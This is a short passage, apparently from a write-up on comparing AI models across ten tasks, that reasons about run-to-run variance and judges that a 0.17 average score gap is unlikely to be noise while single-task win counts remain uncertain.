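If anything, that is slightly too modest about the average. In the repeated sessions, a single session's score on one task typically has a standard deviation of about 0.20. If the stronger model varies about as much, its average over ten tasks has a standard deviation of about 0.06, so a gap of 0.17 is unlikely to be run-to-run noise alone. The caution is justified for single tasks, because the stronger model beat the best of the other four models on four of the ten tasks, and a second session on each could easily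 change that count.
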